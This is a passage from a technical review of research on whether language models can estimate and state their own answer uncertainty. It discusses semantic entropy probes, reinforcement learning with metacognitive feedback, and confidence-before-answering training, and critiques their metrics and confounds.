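A *probe* is a small classifier that takes a model's internal values as input. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) used probes to test whether those values contain the spread. For each question, they recorded the hidden state (the list of numbers a layer produces at one token) and separately sampled ten answers to compute semantic entropy. They labelled each entropy high or low and trained a linear probe to predict the label from the hidden state alone.

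Across four datasets and several Llama, Mistral and Phi models, the probes reached an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95 on short answers. They did almost as well using the state at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. On unfamiliar datasets, probes trained on entropy detected wrong answers better than probes trained on correctness, by 8 to 11 points of AUROC for three smaller models. Entropy computed from ten samples detected wrong answers better than the probes.

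These are 2024 models, but the method is still in use. *SEReDeEP* (2025) builds such probes into a hallucination detector for models that answer from retrieved documents.

A probe can score well without finding a representation of uncertainty. The probe scored highest on BioASQ, which includes many yes-or-no questions. These have low entropy because few answers are possible, and Kossen and colleagues think the probe probably just recognised the question type. To check for such shortcuts, they added a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question. Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, although it had not been trained on such passages. This is better evidence that the probe detects uncertainty, but someone who saw only the text could also have predicted that the passage would make the model's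 answers more consistent.

### Training a model to state its agreement with itself

The probes show that a classifier can extract at least a coarse measure of the spread. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) trains models to state such a measure themselves. The models write a confidence between 0 and 1 after each sentence. The target is the share of other sampled responses that another language model judges consistent with the sentence. Responses that don't address the point count as half. For a one-sentence answer $a$, the target is approximately $p(a)$, the model's own probability of giving that answer. During training, the 32 responses in each GRPO group also serve as the samples, so the targets stay up to date.

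The main reward is one minus the squared gap between stated and measured confidence, averaged over sentences. Smaller rewards cover correctness, calibration against correctness, and format. *Metacognitive feedback* adds a step. After each response, the model rates from 0 to 1 how well its stated confidence matches its internal confidence. Call this rating $F_{\text{pred}}$, and let $F_{\text{gold}}$ be the share of sentences whose stated confidence was within 0.10 of the measured value. Then

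$$Z=1-(F_{\text{pred}}-F_{\text{gold}})^2,$$

and if a response earned more than the group's average for matching its confidence, training multiplies that part of its advantage by $1+Z$. Suppose two responses each have an advantage of 0.6 from this reward and an $F_{\text{gold}}$ of 1. If the model rated the first 0.9 and the second 0.2, their advantages become 1.19 and 0.82.

Liu and colleagues compute a score of one minus the average gap between stated and measured confidence, weighting every level of measured confidence equally. Only a constant confidence of 0 or 1 scores 0.5, although they describe 0.5 as the score for random or constant confidence. If measured confidence covers the full range and answers are one sentence long, always stating 0.5 gives an average gap of 0.25 and a score of 0.75. The table shows their results, averaged over ten datasets, and its last row adds this calculation.

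| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None, with uncertainty expressed in words | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Reward for matching measured confidence | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| The same, with metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Always stating 0.5 (calculated) | 0.75 | 0.75 |

By this standard, ordinary reinforcement learning barely beat a constant for Llama and did much worse for Qwen. Metacognitive feedback reduced the average gap to about 0.16, a third less than the constant's. The models don't seem to have achieved this by reporting values near the middle of the scale. Liu and colleagues found similar results at all levels of measured confidence on PopQA, the dataset of factual questions they used for training, whereas a constant of 0.5 would do well only near the middle.

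The gain from the feedback is harder to judge. The headline improvement of 63% comes from Qwen, whose ordinary run scored 0.75 on PopQA but 0.20 on a hallucination test. Liu and colleagues say ordinary runs often produced gibberish after unclosed formatting tags, so instability may account for much of that difference. Also, the multiplier $1+Z$ is never below 1, so the method strengthens good responses relative to bad ones even when the self-ratings are useless. A run with a constant multiplier would separate this effect from the value of the ratings.

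Before reinforcement learning on PopQA, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 1,800 examples from all ten evaluation datasets, labelled with measured confidence. Without this stage, Llama still scored about 0.8 across the datasets, so its ability transferred from PopQA. Qwen scored 0.69, which was better than before training but worse than a constant estimate.

The reward applies to the whole response, not just the stated confidence, so a model could also earn it by giving the same answer more often. The score wouldn't reveal this, because it weights all levels of measured confidence equally, regardless of how many questions fall at each level.

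### Stating confidence before the answer

When a model states its confidence first, it can't draw on the wording of its answer or on any written reasoning. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*, train models to do this with a method called CoCA. As in CALIBER, the target is the share of right answers in the current group, and the confidence and answer tokens have separate advantages.

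Li and colleagues trained only on mathematics. For Qwen2.5 3B, ECE fell from 0.54 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.66 to 0.14 on factual questions. The model states its confidence in about ten tokens, over 92% fewer than methods that answer first. Much of the fall in ECE could come from removing overconfidence, but they also report that the stated confidence generally separated right answers from wrong ones well.

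The target here is correctness, but the method would need little change to teach the spread. A trainer could replace the share of right answers in a group with the share of answer pairs in that group that match.

Li and colleagues also trained two outside predictors. A separate 1.5-billion-parameter model, given only the question, produced estimates that clustered around 0.5. A probe on the original model's hidden states was better calibrated on mathematics, but this improvement didn't reliably carry over to code and factual questions. CoCA generally outperformed the question-only predictor, as it should if a model has private information about its own performance. However, the comparison is confounded because CoCA kept updating its targets during training, while the outside predictors learned from fixed labels.

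### Missing access or missing training

Two plausible reasons could explain why models describe their spread badly when prompted. The information may be absent from the internal state, or present in a form the model can't put into words. Alternatively, the information may be available, but ordinary training doesn't reward the model for reporting it. Failed prompts don't favor either explanation.

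The evidence suggests that models struggle to state their spread as a single number because they haven't been trained to. Linear probes find the information, and training against measured agreement improves the statements on new questions. GUPO's gains from group targets also support this explanation. Bani-Harouni and colleagues' trained confidence statements predicted correctness slightly better than a classifier on the model's activations, so putting the information into words didn't seem to lose much of it. A more direct test would repeat this comparison with measured spread as the target. If the probe did much better than the trained statement, the difficulty would be in putting the information into words.

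Models may still lack access to the information needed to give a full list of answers and probabilities. A probe that separates high entropy from low doesn't show that the model's state contains all the alternatives. The failed fine-tuning doesn't settle the question either, because it repeated a fixed set of summaries up to 20 times. Puri and colleagues used fresh responses to train models to list several answers with confidences, though they scored them against an answer key. Kirchhof and colleagues suggest that a faster version of their score, which takes under a minute to compute, could serve as a reward. Training on it with fresh samples would show whether the earlier fine-tuning failed because of the training method or because the model lacks the information.

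It is also unclear whether the successful models use information about their own internal state or simply learned which questions tend to produce varied answers. Training a different model on the same agreement labels would help settle this, as would changing a model's spread while keeping the prompt the same. Baldelli and colleagues' training made such a change when it cut the share of Qwen3 14B's most common answer to the weekday question from 80% to about 40%. If a model had learned to state its spread before a change like this, and its statements then followed the change without further training, it would have to be using something other than the question. If it still reported 80%, it would be repeating what it had learned about its earlier spread.

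Most of this evidence concerns direct answers. Kossen and colleagues' probes predicted the entropy of short factual replies, and Liu and colleagues turned off extended reasoning. When answers vary because the model may take different lines of reasoning, a model that states its spread at the start has to predict reasoning it hasn't done yet. If it waits until the end, it has followed only one of those lines. CoCA's results on mathematics suggest that a model can predict its success rate in advance to some extent, but predicting how its wrong answers will be distributed may be considerably harder.
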